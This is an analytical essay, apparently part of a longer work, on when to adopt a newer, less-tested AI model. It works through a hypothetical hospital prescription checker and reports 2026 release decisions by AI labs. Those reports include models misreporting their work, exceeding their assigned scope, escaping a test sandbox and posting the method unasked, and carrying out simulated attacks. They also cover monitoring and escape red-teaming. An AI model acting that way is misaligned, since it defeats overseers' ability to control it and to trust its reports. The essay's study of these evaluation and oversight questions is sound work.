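| Risky mix of five drugs in a patient with failing kidneys | Nothing reliable | No |

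B's greater ability should help most with the two kinds of order it can't clear alone. If a simple program could recognise a dangerous mix of five drugs, the hospital wouldn't need B to do it. Flying well is also hard, but engineers can often work out whether an aircraft is within its stable range without knowing how to fly it best. The hospital can still let B raise alerts on those two kinds of order, as long as A or a pharmacist also checks them.

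Open-ended advice fits the design even less well. If a doctor asks B how to treat a patient with three illnesses, no single quantity shows whether the answer is near a limit, and the worst mistake may be something B left out. There may also be no safe fallback. Holding an order for vitamins does no harm, but a patient with sepsis needs antibiotics quickly. ASTM notes that its practice isn't a one-size-fits-all strategy.

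Narrowing what a model can do makes limits easier to state. Sha gives the example of a pump that delivers morphine when a patient presses a button. Nobody can verify the patient, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does, and a fixed cap on the hourly dose would provide much of that safety. Similarly, the hospital could let B hold an order but never change one.

ASTM also expects that engineers can upgrade the complex component after certification with few changes to the approval. In the hospital, C could then replace B with little new testing, but only if the guard catches every dangerous error. If a dose checker catches 95% of the overdoses that B misses, safety still depends partly on B. If a new model missed ten times as many overdoses, about ten times as many would get past both the model and the checker.

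### Running B silently beside A

Before B makes any decisions, the hospital can run it on live orders and log its alerts without showing them to the wards. In seven weeks B would read about 67,000 orders, of which about 670 would be dangerous. That is roughly the number of extra cases B needs to match A's upper bound, and the pharmacists would take three months to prepare that many test cases. If A and B disagree on 1,000 of the live orders, the pharmacists can read just those and see most of the differences between the models.

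The orders come from real wards, with their usual mix of patients and untidy notes, so B has fewer clues that it is being tested. Running B silently also makes some of its decisions easier to judge. Salako and Muhammad explain that later events can settle whether a car's safety monitor was right, as long as no intervention changed those events. Nobody acts on B's silent alerts, so if A passes an order that B flagged, the patient's later record may show which model was right.

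But a hospital that waited for that record would have a correct warning in its log while the patient took the drug. The pharmacists should read such disagreements at once, even though this means the run is no longer completely silent.

If both models pass a dangerous order, reviewing their disagreements won't catch it, and a random sample of agreed orders would rarely include it. Silent running also doesn't show how staff react to B. Doctors can't dispute alerts they don't see, so the pharmacists wouldn't discover that B withdraws its alerts under pressure. They also wouldn't learn whether nurses understand B's wording.

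### Releasing B in stages

Once B starts making decisions, the hospital can begin with one ward and add others as B's record grows. Aircraft makers have long done something similar. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that an aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more over its lifetime but perhaps only 1,000 test flights before certification. Those tests are too few to justify confidence in the whole lifetime, but they only have to justify the first six months with a small fleet. That fleet's safe flights then provide evidence for flying a larger one.

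Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, work out how fast such a fleet may grow. They use conservative Bayesian inference, the method that assumes the worst case consistent with what the assessor believes. Let P be the assessor's probability, before operation begins, that the system has no fault that could cause an accident. Suppose it then completes a certain amount of operation safely, and the assessor wants to know whether it will complete k times as much again. The worst case is a faulty system that is good enough to have survived so far but bad enough to fail soon. If x is the chance that a faulty system would have survived so far, the confidence in further safe operation is the lowest value, over all x from 0 to 1, of:

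[P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P)x]

With P at 90% and k at 5, the lowest value is 94%, at x of about 0.69.

In Bishop and colleagues' example of a test fleet, the assessor is 80% sure that the car causes no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres, a rate low enough to treat as zero over a short trial. If the assessor requires 90% confidence that each stage will be free of accidents, each stage may include up to three times as much driving as all the earlier stages combined. After one car drives for a month, three cars may drive for the next month. The total is then four car-months, which would support twelve more, but Bishop and colleagues use only nine cars in the third month. That brings the total to 13 car-months, which supports 39 more, so the nine cars may continue for another 4.3 months.

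An assessor with a weaker starting belief must go more slowly. To have 95% confidence in each stage, an assessor whose starting belief is 92% may operate for five times as long as before, one who starts at 82% for the same time as before, and one who starts at 50% for a fifth as long.

The hospital would have trouble justifying a strong initial belief that B has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues think such a belief is plausible for very simple systems, but generally not for ones that rely heavily on machine learning. They suggest that a simple safety monitor might justify it in a controlled environment, so staged release works best for a system that already has well-defined limits. The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Orders from one small ward may not cover the full range B will receive from the others, and a vendor update could invalidate the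 case for continuing. A single accident also destroys the confidence completely, so the hospital would have to apply the method to fatal misses, because even a good model will make some minor ones.

*Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk on testing self-driving cars, says that using accident-free driving to justify more driving puts the public at undue risk, even when engineers argue that the car is probably perfect. It makes the same objection to releasing updates in phases. A small first stage exposes fewer people to the risk that the initial belief in the system's safety is wrong, but each of them faces the same risk. It proposes that each stage should depend on the *safety case*, the structured argument for why the system is safe enough. The hospital would then have to explain why B should be safe on the next ward, as well as report that nobody has been hurt on the first.

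### Letting B answer only when it is confident

The hospital could also let B clear an order only when its confidence is above a threshold, and send the rest to a pharmacist. A higher threshold should mean fewer errors among the orders B clears but more work for the pharmacists. This depends on B being more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, which isn't always true of newer models.

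Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, studied how often such a gate can be certified from a limited amount of data. Their test takes the cases that the model chose to answer, calculates an upper bound on its error rate, and certifies the gate only if the bound is within the permitted rate. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small language model, had to make single calls to software tools. It got 83% of them right without a gate. Priye and colleagues then measured the average share of calls that a certified gate would let through:

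| Required success rate | One certificate for all calls | Separate certificates for four kinds of call |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% | 84% |
| 80% | 79% | 41% |
| 90% | 17% | 9% |

The gate let every call through at the 70% requirement and almost none at 90%, partly because there was too little evidence. The model would have met the 80% requirement by answering everything, but the sample was often too small to prove it. The averages count a gate that failed certification as letting nothing through, so the 17% average is not the exact share of calls on which the model was reliable. Other systems did better, including a content moderation program that was right 89% of the time and still handled 97% of comments at the 90% requirement.

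The number of test cases needed depends heavily on the gap between the gate's true error rate and the limit being certified. If the true rate is 5%, testers need 179 answered cases to have an 80% chance of certifying that the rate is at most 10%. To certify fifty groups separately, they need 450 cases in each group, or 13,407 in each if the true rate is 9%.

The hospital's requirement is far stricter than 10%. To match A's upper bound, B would need to answer about 760 cases without a miss, not counting those it passes to a pharmacist. If B answers only half of the dangerous orders, the pharmacists will have to prepare about 1,520 cases.

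A certificate can also become invalid when conditions change. In a test of programs that sort customer requests, Priye and colleagues raised the share of requests outside the program's range to 30%, and the success rate on answered requests fell to 75%. Adjusting for the known change restored the rate to about 94%, but the gate then handled only 46% of requests. A hospital that opened a new kind of clinic would have to certify B's threshold again.

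### Errors that both models make

The hospital might run A and B together and raise an alert if either model flags an order. If each misses 0.2% of dangerous orders and their errors are independent, one dangerous order in 250,000 will get past both, or about one every 50 years at this hospital. But if B misses half of the dangerous orders that A misses, five a year will get past both.

Sha questioned the widely held belief that diverse software is robust, and two language models may be less diverse than they seem. They may have been trained on much of the same text, and in the hospital they read the same incomplete notes. The pharmacists can test B on A's six known misses, but even if B catches all six, it could still miss up to 39% of the other cases A misses, or about four a year.

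The dose checker's record with A doesn't carry over to B either. Bishop and colleagues make the same point about safety monitors used with different cars. Suppose most of the overdoses A misses are tenfold errors, which a checker with fixed dose limits catches easily. B may catch those itself and miss only doses that are normal for most patients but too high for someone with failing kidneys. The checker would then stop a much smaller share of the overdoses B misses than of those A misses, even though B misses fewer.

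### When people stop checking

Many of these designs use a person as the last fallback. In one example from Nagarajan and colleagues' paper, the pilot can disengage a machine-learning autopilot or take the controls. This works only if the pilot notices that something is wrong.

Reviewers find it harder to stay alert when the system is nearly always right. If B misses five dangerous orders a year, a pharmacist who re-reads 200 cleared orders a day will find one about every two years, and may start to skim. The pharmacist's signature then adds little protection, even though everyone else may rely on it.

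The hospital can measure this by slipping invented dangerous orders into the pharmacists' queue, with a safeguard that stops the pharmacy from filling them. If the pharmacists catch 80% of these in January and 40% in June, the hospital will know before a patient is hurt that the fallback has weakened. For the riskiest orders, it could also ask pharmacists to record their own judgement before they see B's.

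If pharmacists reviewed only the orders where B's confidence was low, they would find real errors more often, which may help them stay alert. But nobody would then re-read the orders that B got wrong with high confidence, so the hospital would still need to check some of the high-confidence orders.

### Testing the combination

A, B, the dose checker and the pharmacists together form a new system, and their separate records don't show how it will perform. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, argue that organisations should evaluate the whole policy that decides when a model answers, when something checks it and when a person takes over. They also argue for setting hard limits on the probability of severe failures before comparing systems on cost and usefulness, so that a system's low cost can't make up for its danger.

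They also warn that under heavy load, a system near its computing limit may switch off a check or cut the notes that the model reads. The hospital should therefore test the combination on its busiest day and follow each alert until someone acts on it. If B sends 40 doubtful orders at night to a ward with one pharmacist, the fallback may fail even though every program works as designed.

The most optimistic estimate, which assumes that the two models' errors are independent, is that together they miss one dangerous order in 250,000. The hospital can't confirm this by testing, because it would need about 750,000 cases without a miss, or 150 years of its dangerous prescriptions. Even 3,000 cases without a miss would leave the upper bound on the miss rate 250 times higher than the estimate.

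## What developers and regulators chose in 2025 and 2026

AI developers face a version of the hospital's choice whenever they finish a model: they can release it, hold it back for more work, or leave customers with the model they already have. In 2025 they usually released the new model. OpenAI gave testers days with o3, compared with months for GPT-4, and even a long test left little time to act on the results. According to miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its August 2025 release, apparently the longest documented window among recent models. METR shared its preliminary results six days before the release. In 2026 developers held several models back, though rarely because a model lacked a test record.

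### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) writes that people expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. On September 28, OpenAI said it had shelved the release. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, so customers still had recent models to use.

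Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI shelved the model after internal tests in which it sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* adds that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations that nobody has named.

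These two faults are worse together, especially in a model meant to need less supervision. A user who checks on such a model only occasionally depends on its account of its own work, so if it oversteps and then misreports what it did, the user may never find out.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it did badly on tests for scope and honesty. That reason would not apply to the hospital's Model B, which has passed all 100 of its tests. The pharmacists hesitate to use B because 100 tests are too few. More tests could have measured Astra's fault more precisely, but only further work on the model could have removed it. The episode supports investing in evaluation more than it supports preferring older models, because without those tests OpenAI would probably have released the more capable model in October.

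GPT-6 Astra, the older model, wasn't proven either. It had been public for less than four weeks when OpenAI shelved its successor, and AISI reported that same day that GPT-6 Astra had carried out simulated supply chain attacks. Both models were little tested, and OpenAI chose the one that did better on the measures available.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 mainly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reports that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. When researchers asked an early version to try to break out of a test environment and contact a colleague, Sam Bowman, it escaped and emailed him. It also posted details of its method on public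 websites, which nobody had asked it to do.

Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered $100 million in credits for organisations to audit their systems, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similarly capable model. Restricting who may use a capable model is another way to limit its use. Most of the benefit came from a small group of expert users, so Anthropic could restrict access without losing much of it. A hospital can do this less easily, because patients on every ward would benefit from B.

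Anthropic also said it would try new safeguards against hacking on less capable models first, and it released Claude Opus 4.7 with them. If a filter fails on a weaker model, an attacker gains less, and the developer learns from the failure. But a filter's success on a weaker model is only partial evidence that it will work on a stronger one, which may produce dangerous code that the filter's designers have never seen.

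OpenAI had staged its 2019 release of GPT-2, a text generator, differently, withholding the full version and publishing increasingly large versions over nine months (The Decoder, *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*). The harms it feared never appeared, perhaps partly because other people had built similar models by then. There was more evidence of Mythos's risks, since software makers could confirm the vulnerabilities it found and repair them. It was harder for outsiders to check Anthropic's claim that Mythos circumvented restrictions less often than earlier models.

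Restricting access to Mythos didn't fully work. According to the newsletter Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up a good part of a several-month lead.

### Withheld from the public but used inside the company

A company can withhold a model from customers while its own staff use it every day. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that safety rules should cover this internal use, because employees could misuse the model, the model could act against its developer's wishes, and thieves could steal its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Transformer describes a less visible danger, in which a model that helps write research code falsifies figures or steers researchers away from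 a useful result, and the next model might then inherit a problem that nobody knew to look for.

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* objects to delaying a model's public release unless the developer also delays development and internal use. Its examples include Mythos and another Anthropic model, Claude Fable, whose release was delayed by US export controls. If a company keeps building with a model that the public can't see, its private capabilities move further ahead while outsiders learn less about them. Delaying release may still prevent misuse, as Anthropic hoped with Mythos, but it doesn't give anyone more time to study the model before the company uses it to build the next one.

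### Compulsory waiting periods

On November 30, 2026, Amodei published a second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and announced that Anthropic would try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable (The Standard). Alignment, security and safety work is exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

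Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor and would let a qualified agency extend it.

Such a wait slows development most when new models speed up research a great deal. Suppose a laboratory would need 120 days to build its next model with the help of its current one, and that a newly trained model would let staff work s times as fast. During a wait of w days, staff continue with the old model, so not all of that time is lost. The wait adds:

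w × (1 − 1/s) days

This holds for waits of up to 120 days. The total time to build the next model is then:

| Wait | New model makes research 20% faster | Twice as fast | Five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 days | 60 days | 24 days |
| 14 days | 102 days | 67 days | 35 days |
| 60 days | 110 days | 90 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 115 days | 105 days | 96 days |

A 14-day wait delays the laboratory by about two days if the new model is only a little more useful. If the new model makes research five times as fast, a 90-day wait quadruples the time to the next model. The calculation leaves out work that no model can speed up, such as a long training run on a fixed set of computers. But it shows why Amodei's comparison is apt, and why the 14-day version may change very little at first.

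People can also use the wait to study the model. Fourteen calendar days contain ten working days, half the time considered appropriate for most evaluations under the European code of practice. Sixty calendar days contain about 43 working days, and ninety contain about 64.

Anna Wang's proposal for a wait that grows from 10 days towards 90 is more closely linked to testing than Anthropic's rule. She would have the tests come before any use inside the company, while Anthropic's rule lets staff use a new model at once for safety work and anything else that isn't research on more capable models. The main difficulty with her proposal is that a developer could run only a few tests and let the rest of the wait pass.

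A simpler rule would let laboratories use only publicly released models in their own research. Outsiders could then examine every model used to build another, and nobody would have to count days. But a company that wanted to use its new model would have a strong reason to release it early, with whatever safeguards were ready. Anthropic, for example, could have used Mythos in its research only after releasing it to the public, which it considered too dangerous. The rule would also need an exemption for safety research, because researchers can't make an unreleased model safer without running it.

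### Objections to the speed limit

Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic is keeping to its 14 days. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capability work, and that the essay doesn't mention anyone checking the 14 days or publishing a log of how staff used the model. The two kinds of work are hard to separate even in good faith. For example, a better method for finding mistakes in a model's reasoning makes the model safer, but may also make the next model more capable.

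When the rule starts to apply also matters, because developers save intermediate versions of a model during training, and a late one may be nearly as useful as the finished model. If the rule applies only after training ends, staff could spend the last month of training using a version that the rule doesn't cover.

A law could address both problems by giving an inspector access to the company's records, but its success would then depend heavily on the inspector. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would regulate it (Freedom Bunker). He also expects large laboratories to shape the rules and keep smaller rivals out. Amodei's proposal would exempt most small firms because it applies only to companies at or near the frontier, but a firm trying to reach the frontier would still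 face the same costs as Anthropic with much less money.

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, raises a different objection. He agrees that humans must keep practical control over how AI systems build their successors, and supports laws to ensure this. But people have long used AI to improve AI, and he worries that a broad fear of the practice will hold back medicine, economic growth and national security. A waiting period is less drastic than the bans he fears, though it applies to ordinary research assistance as well as to AI that works without supervision.

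### OpenAI's safety reviews

OpenAI chose safety reviews over a fixed waiting period. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, the company trains and tests the model in isolated environments. Employees then use it for practical work, followed by outside customers. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI says it now prepares safety cases and requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

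OpenAI's protections change as a model moves through the stages. During training, when staff know least about how the model behaves, the company relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. It has stopped giving frontier models live internet access during training, and it has teams of its strongest models try to escape so that staff can find the gaps. Once a model has wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system. Reviewers judge whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and access.

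They also consider *monitorability*, which is how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. A hospital could likewise ask how often B errs and how likely the pharmacists are to notice when it does.

Unlike a fixed wait, a review can take account of what the tests found. Reviewers can hold a model with a serious fault at its current stage beyond 90 days, or let a harmless one advance after ten. But the reviewers work for the company that wants to release the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior management may accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee provides oversight. The November post says only that the group of leaders "may" review the decisions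 about each stage.

The Preparedness Framework already required some protections before release. OpenAI committed not to deploy a model that reached its "High" threshold for a dangerous ability until it had sufficiently reduced the risk, and to have safeguards during development for any model that reached "Critical". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with European and Californian law, covers models used outside the company, but covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model evading oversight. The November reviews go further than this, but they are company policy, which OpenAI can change.

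### What outsiders have checked

Most of what is known about these decisions comes from the companies. OpenAI ran the tests that led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and no outside group has reported repeating them. Shelving a finished product is expensive and embarrassing, which makes OpenAI's account more believable, but it doesn't show how far the model fell below the company's standard.

Anthropic says it has delayed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It says it moved staff to security work during this time and fixed over 18,000 security issues. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models. Tech Trenches notes that no outsider saw the original schedule. However, Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, filed in October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and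 a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. This is indirect evidence that the delay is real, but not that six weeks of work made the model any safer.

METR, an outside organisation, worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. It concluded that in late 2026 the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. This is the best evidence for Amodei's speed limit, but Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR had found most informative. Hyperdimensional reports that some sceptics attribute the speed-up to faster growth in spending on computing. Because METR's estimate compares two periods, it also doesn't measure how much one new model speeds up research compared with the last, which the waiting-period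 calculation needs.

METR got its access because Anthropic had promised to give evaluators nearly the same access as employees. The blogger thezvi, who supports the idea, writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully kept that promise, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", but his company had lobbied for less than his essay calls for. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Washington, under which only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only if the model was about to cause a disaster, defined as over $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

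### Rules for changing an approved system

Regulators of medical devices and aircraft have had to decide for much longer when a changed product needs new approval. The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, after a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects whether the system still meets those requirements or alters the purpose for which it was assessed.

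If the prescription checker is a high-risk system, replacing A with B would probably count as a substantial modification, because the evidence that the checker is accurate and robust would be about a different model. Under the Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and is responsible for testing and documentation, so a hospital that put B into a product approved with A might take on those duties itself.

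The Act also treats existing systems more leniently than new ones. A high-risk system already in use before the rules take effect generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply anyway. A vendor can therefore avoid the new requirements for years by not making significant improvements to an old model.

European aviation guidance is stricter about models that change by themselves. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models trained in advance and frozen at approval, but not those that keep learning in flight. Engineers can still retrain a frozen model and submit the new version as a design change. Under the general rules for aircraft, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on matters such as reliability or operating characteristics, and major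 otherwise. Some manufacturers may approve minor changes themselves. But retraining can alter a model's response to any input, so engineers would find it hard to show that the change is minor.

### How repeated approval can preserve a worse model

Suppose every change to the hospital's model needs approval, which takes a year. The vendor finishes an improved version every four months, and each misses 20% fewer dangerous prescriptions than the last. The first update is ready in month 4 but reaches the wards in month 16, when the vendor already has three newer versions. In those 16 months, A misses about 13 dangerous prescriptions. Installing each update as it came out would have reduced that to about 10.

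In exchange for those three or four extra misses, the hospital gets protection against a bad update. If one of the three updates that it would have installed by then missed 3% of dangerous prescriptions, that update would miss 50 in the four months before its replacement arrived. If reviewers would catch such an update, the year of review would prevent more misses than it caused, on average, as long as the chance of one was above about 7%. The rule does more harm than good where updates are dependable and reviews are slow.

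Vendors can lengthen the delay. If each application is expensive, a vendor will save up small fixes and submit them together, or never submit them. Leaving A as it is requires no application. The Act requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, which may reveal that A has become less accurate, but they can meet that duty without comparing A with B.

Approving the tests in advance, as the FDA does through change control plans, shortens the delay without dropping the tests. This works for repairs the vendor can foresee. A regulator could also require the operator to compare the approved model with a newer one every year and explain its choice if the newer one did better. The Pentagon's 30-day target creates the opposite problem, because officials must justify keeping an old model even when nobody has had time to test the new one.

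## A worked decision and the points where it reverses

How long to wait before adopting a new model depends on how likely it is to have a serious defect and how much harm the old one does in the meantime, so neither a 30-day deadline nor a year's review can suit every model. The hospital can combine both factors in one calculation. Every figure below is hypothetical, and some would be hard to measure.

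Suppose twenty hospitals of this size choose a model together. It will read 100,000 dangerous prescriptions in a year, and then a newer model will probably replace it. A misses 0.2% of these prescriptions, or 200. If B is sound, it misses 0.05%, or 50. But B may have the defect from the earlier example and withdraw its alert whenever a doctor objects. If so, it misses 5%, or 5,000. B would have passed its 100 test cases with or without the defect, because nobody disputed an alert in them.

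### How likely a defect the hospitals can accept

Let d be the probability that B has the defect. B's expected miss rate is then:

0.05% × (1 − d) + 5% × d

This equals A's 0.2% when d is (0.2 − 0.05)/(5 − 0.05), or about 3%. B is better on average only if d is below that. The threshold is so low because switching to a defective B adds 4,800 misses a year, 32 times the 150 that switching to a sound B avoids.

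The misses may also differ in severity. Doctors might object most often to alerts about strong painkillers, so the misses that the defect causes could be worse than A's. If each of them does ten times as much harm, the break-even probability falls to about 0.3%. (This applies the factor of ten only to misses caused by the defect. If all of B's misses were ten times as severe, even a sound B would do more harm than A.)

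Other changes move the break-even point just as far:

| Assumption | B is better if the chance of the defect is below |
|---|---|
| As above | 3% |
| The defect's misses are ten times as severe | 0.3% |
| A's true miss rate is 0.39%, its upper bound | 7% |
| B also catches 1,000 dangerous orders a year that A can't recognise | 23% |
| The defect makes B miss 0.5% of dangerous orders instead of 5% | 33% |

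The fourth row also counts the risky drug combinations that B would catch and A would miss, which come to 50 a year at one hospital and so 1,000 across twenty. Keeping A then means 1,200 missed orders a year instead of 200. This assumes that even a defective B would catch nearly all of the 1,000.

If the break-even point is 23%, the pharmacists may need only a rough estimate of d, the chance of an unseen defect. If it is 3%, they may be unable to decide, because they would have to distinguish a 2% chance from a 4% chance, and more typed orders wouldn't help them do that.

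### What more testing is worth

Suppose the pharmacists settle on 10%. They could keep A, switch to B now, or keep A for the first 20,000 dangerous prescriptions, about 73 days, while they test B with a new suite:

| Choice | Expected misses in the year |
|---|---|
| Keep A | 200 |
| Switch to B now | 545 |
| Test for 73 days with a suite certain to reveal the defect, then choose | 92 |
| Test for 73 days with a suite that can't reveal it, then switch because B passed | 476 |

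The 545 is 90% of 50 plus 10% of 5,000. The 92 is the sum of 40, 36 and 16. A misses 40 dangerous prescriptions during the test. There is then a 90% chance that B is sound and misses 40 of the remaining 80,000, which adds an expected 36. There is a 10% chance that the suite exposes the defect, so the hospitals stay with A and it misses another 160, which adds an expected 16.

*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) recommends calculating two values before an organisation pays for a trial of an AI system: the value of perfect information, which is the most any trial could be worth, and the value of the particular trial. If the hospitals could learn today, for free, whether B has the defect, they would expect 65 misses in the year. Perfect information is therefore worth 135 avoided misses, compared with keeping A. The 73-day test is expected to avoid 108. The other 27 are the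 additional misses expected from leaving patients with A during the test, when B was probably sound.

Testing is only this valuable if the suite can find the defect. If it can't, B always passes, and hospitals that trust the result will expect 476 misses, more than twice as many as if they had never tested B. For a suite that reveals the defect with probability s, the expected number of misses is:

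476 − 384s

This falls below 200 only when s is above about 72%. A pass on a suite with a 72% chance of revealing the defect lowers the defect's probability from 10% to 3%, which is the same break-even point as before. If the suite is weaker, the hospitals should keep A even when B passes, so the test can't change their choice.

The afternoon the pharmacists spent disputing B's alerts had an 80% chance of exposing this defect. As the only test, it would cause almost no delay and bring the expected number of misses to about 161. A 73-day test suite with the same 80% chance would bring it to 169. For this defect, the extra weeks of testing are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of finding it.

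If the defect is less likely, a long test may not be worth the wait. At a 1% chance of the defect, switching to B now leads to about 100 expected misses, while running the 73-day test first leads to about 81. The test would stop being worthwhile at that chance if it took longer than about 118 days. If the chance is below about 0.6%, even 73 days is too long.

If the hospitals have already signed a contract committing them to B after 73 days, they should expect 476 misses even with a perfect suite. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that evaluation is valuable only if it leads to repairs that depend on its findings. In the company deployment it studied, evaluators had new findings every two weeks, but the company changed the live system only three times in five months. After one change in April, critical failures rose for six weeks before they fell. The study interprets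 this as a delay between finding a problem and repairing it, but notes that bundling changes into a few releases would produce the same pattern.

### Switching now and watching closely

The figure of 545 assumes that a defective B would stay in use for a year and miss 5,000 dangerous prescriptions. If the hospitals would notice the problem and go back to A, switching now looks much better, because the expected number of misses falls to 65, plus about 1.3 for each day that a defective B would stay in use.

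If they would withdraw the less-tested model within about 20 days, switching now is better than running the 73-day test first, even if the test suite is perfect. If they took six weeks to withdraw it, they would expect about 120 misses, which is worse than testing first but better than keeping A. Keeping A all year would be better only if they took more than about 103 days.

The hospitals may realistically be able to notice this defect and withdraw B within twenty days. A defective B would miss about 14 dangerous prescriptions a day across the twenty hospitals. If monitoring found one miss in ten, the pharmacists would learn of more than one a day, compared with about five a year if B were sound. But tracing a patient's illness to a missed alert could take weeks. If the defect's misses were ten times as severe, testing first would be the better choice unless the hospitals could notice the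 defect and withdraw B within about two days.

Someone may think that discovering a defect through patients' injuries is worse than accepting the same number of injuries under A. That person will want to test first, even where switching without further testing would lead to fewer injuries in total.

### Three rules for choosing

All of this assumes that the hospitals should minimise expected harm. They could instead choose the model with the lowest upper bound on its miss rate, or the one that would do least harm in the worst plausible case. The three rules can give different answers:

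| Situation | Lowest expected harm | Lowest upper bound | Least harm in the worst plausible case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of the defect, 100 clean cases for B | B | A | A |
| 10% chance, 100 clean cases | A | A | A |
| 10% chance, 1,000 clean cases, none with a dispute | A | B | A |

*Lowest expected harm* suits an organisation that makes many of these decisions, such as a national health service, because good and bad luck will tend to even out. Claxton (1999) defends a similar approach in health economics, arguing in *The irrelevance of inference* that health technologies should be evaluated as decisions to be made instead of as hypotheses to be tested. The weakness is that someone has to supply d, and a manager who wants B can put it at 2% without anyone being able to prove that it is 4%.

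*Lowest upper bound* avoids that argument because it uses only test results. Safety engineers and regulators might defend it as a rule they can apply equally to every vendor. By the 3/n rule, however, 1,000 typed orders without a miss would put B's upper bound at 0.3%, below A's 0.39%, and the hospitals would switch to a model with a 10% chance of missing 5,000 dangerous prescriptions. In the first row of the table, the hospitals would wrongly keep A, with about 100 extra misses a year, because B has been tested on too few cases to confirm what the pharmacists already have good reason to believe.

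Srivastava combines the first two rules. An organisation calculates the expected annual loss from an AI system and compares it with a fixed limit. It credits a safeguard only with the lower end of the 95% range for its catch rate in live tests. In an invented example, an AI system issues refunds, 1% of which are unsafe and cost $200 each. At 300 cases a day, the expected loss without a safeguard is $219,000 a year, which is within the limit of $300,000. At 1,644 cases a day it is $1.2 million, so the safeguard must stop 75% of the unsafe refunds, but the company's 600 daily reviews would stop only 31%. In the choice between A and B, the number of prescriptions doesn't affect which is better on average, because it multiplies the harm from both. But a model that stays within a fixed limit on one ward may exceed it across twenty hospitals.

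Under the rule *least harm in the worst plausible case*, the hospitals compare A's 200 misses with a defective B's 5,000 and keep A. Someone responsible for a nuclear plant might choose this way, because a good average doesn't make up for a single disaster. But *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves that when the data can't fully settle how well a new option works, a decision-maker who follows this rule will keep the existing option whatever the data show. The hospitals would therefore keep A even if B passed a million typed orders.

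The result also depends on which failures the pharmacists consider plausible. If they accept that A, like B, might defer to doctors, A's worst case becomes slightly worse than B's, because A would have the same defect and a higher ordinary miss rate. The rule then favors B.

The economist Charles Manski prefers to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best one available. *Econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) applies this rule to public policy. Keeping A has a regret of 150 misses if B is sound and none if B is defective. Switching to B has a regret of 4,800 misses if B is defective and none if it is sound. If the hospitals had to use one model everywhere, they would keep A under this rule.

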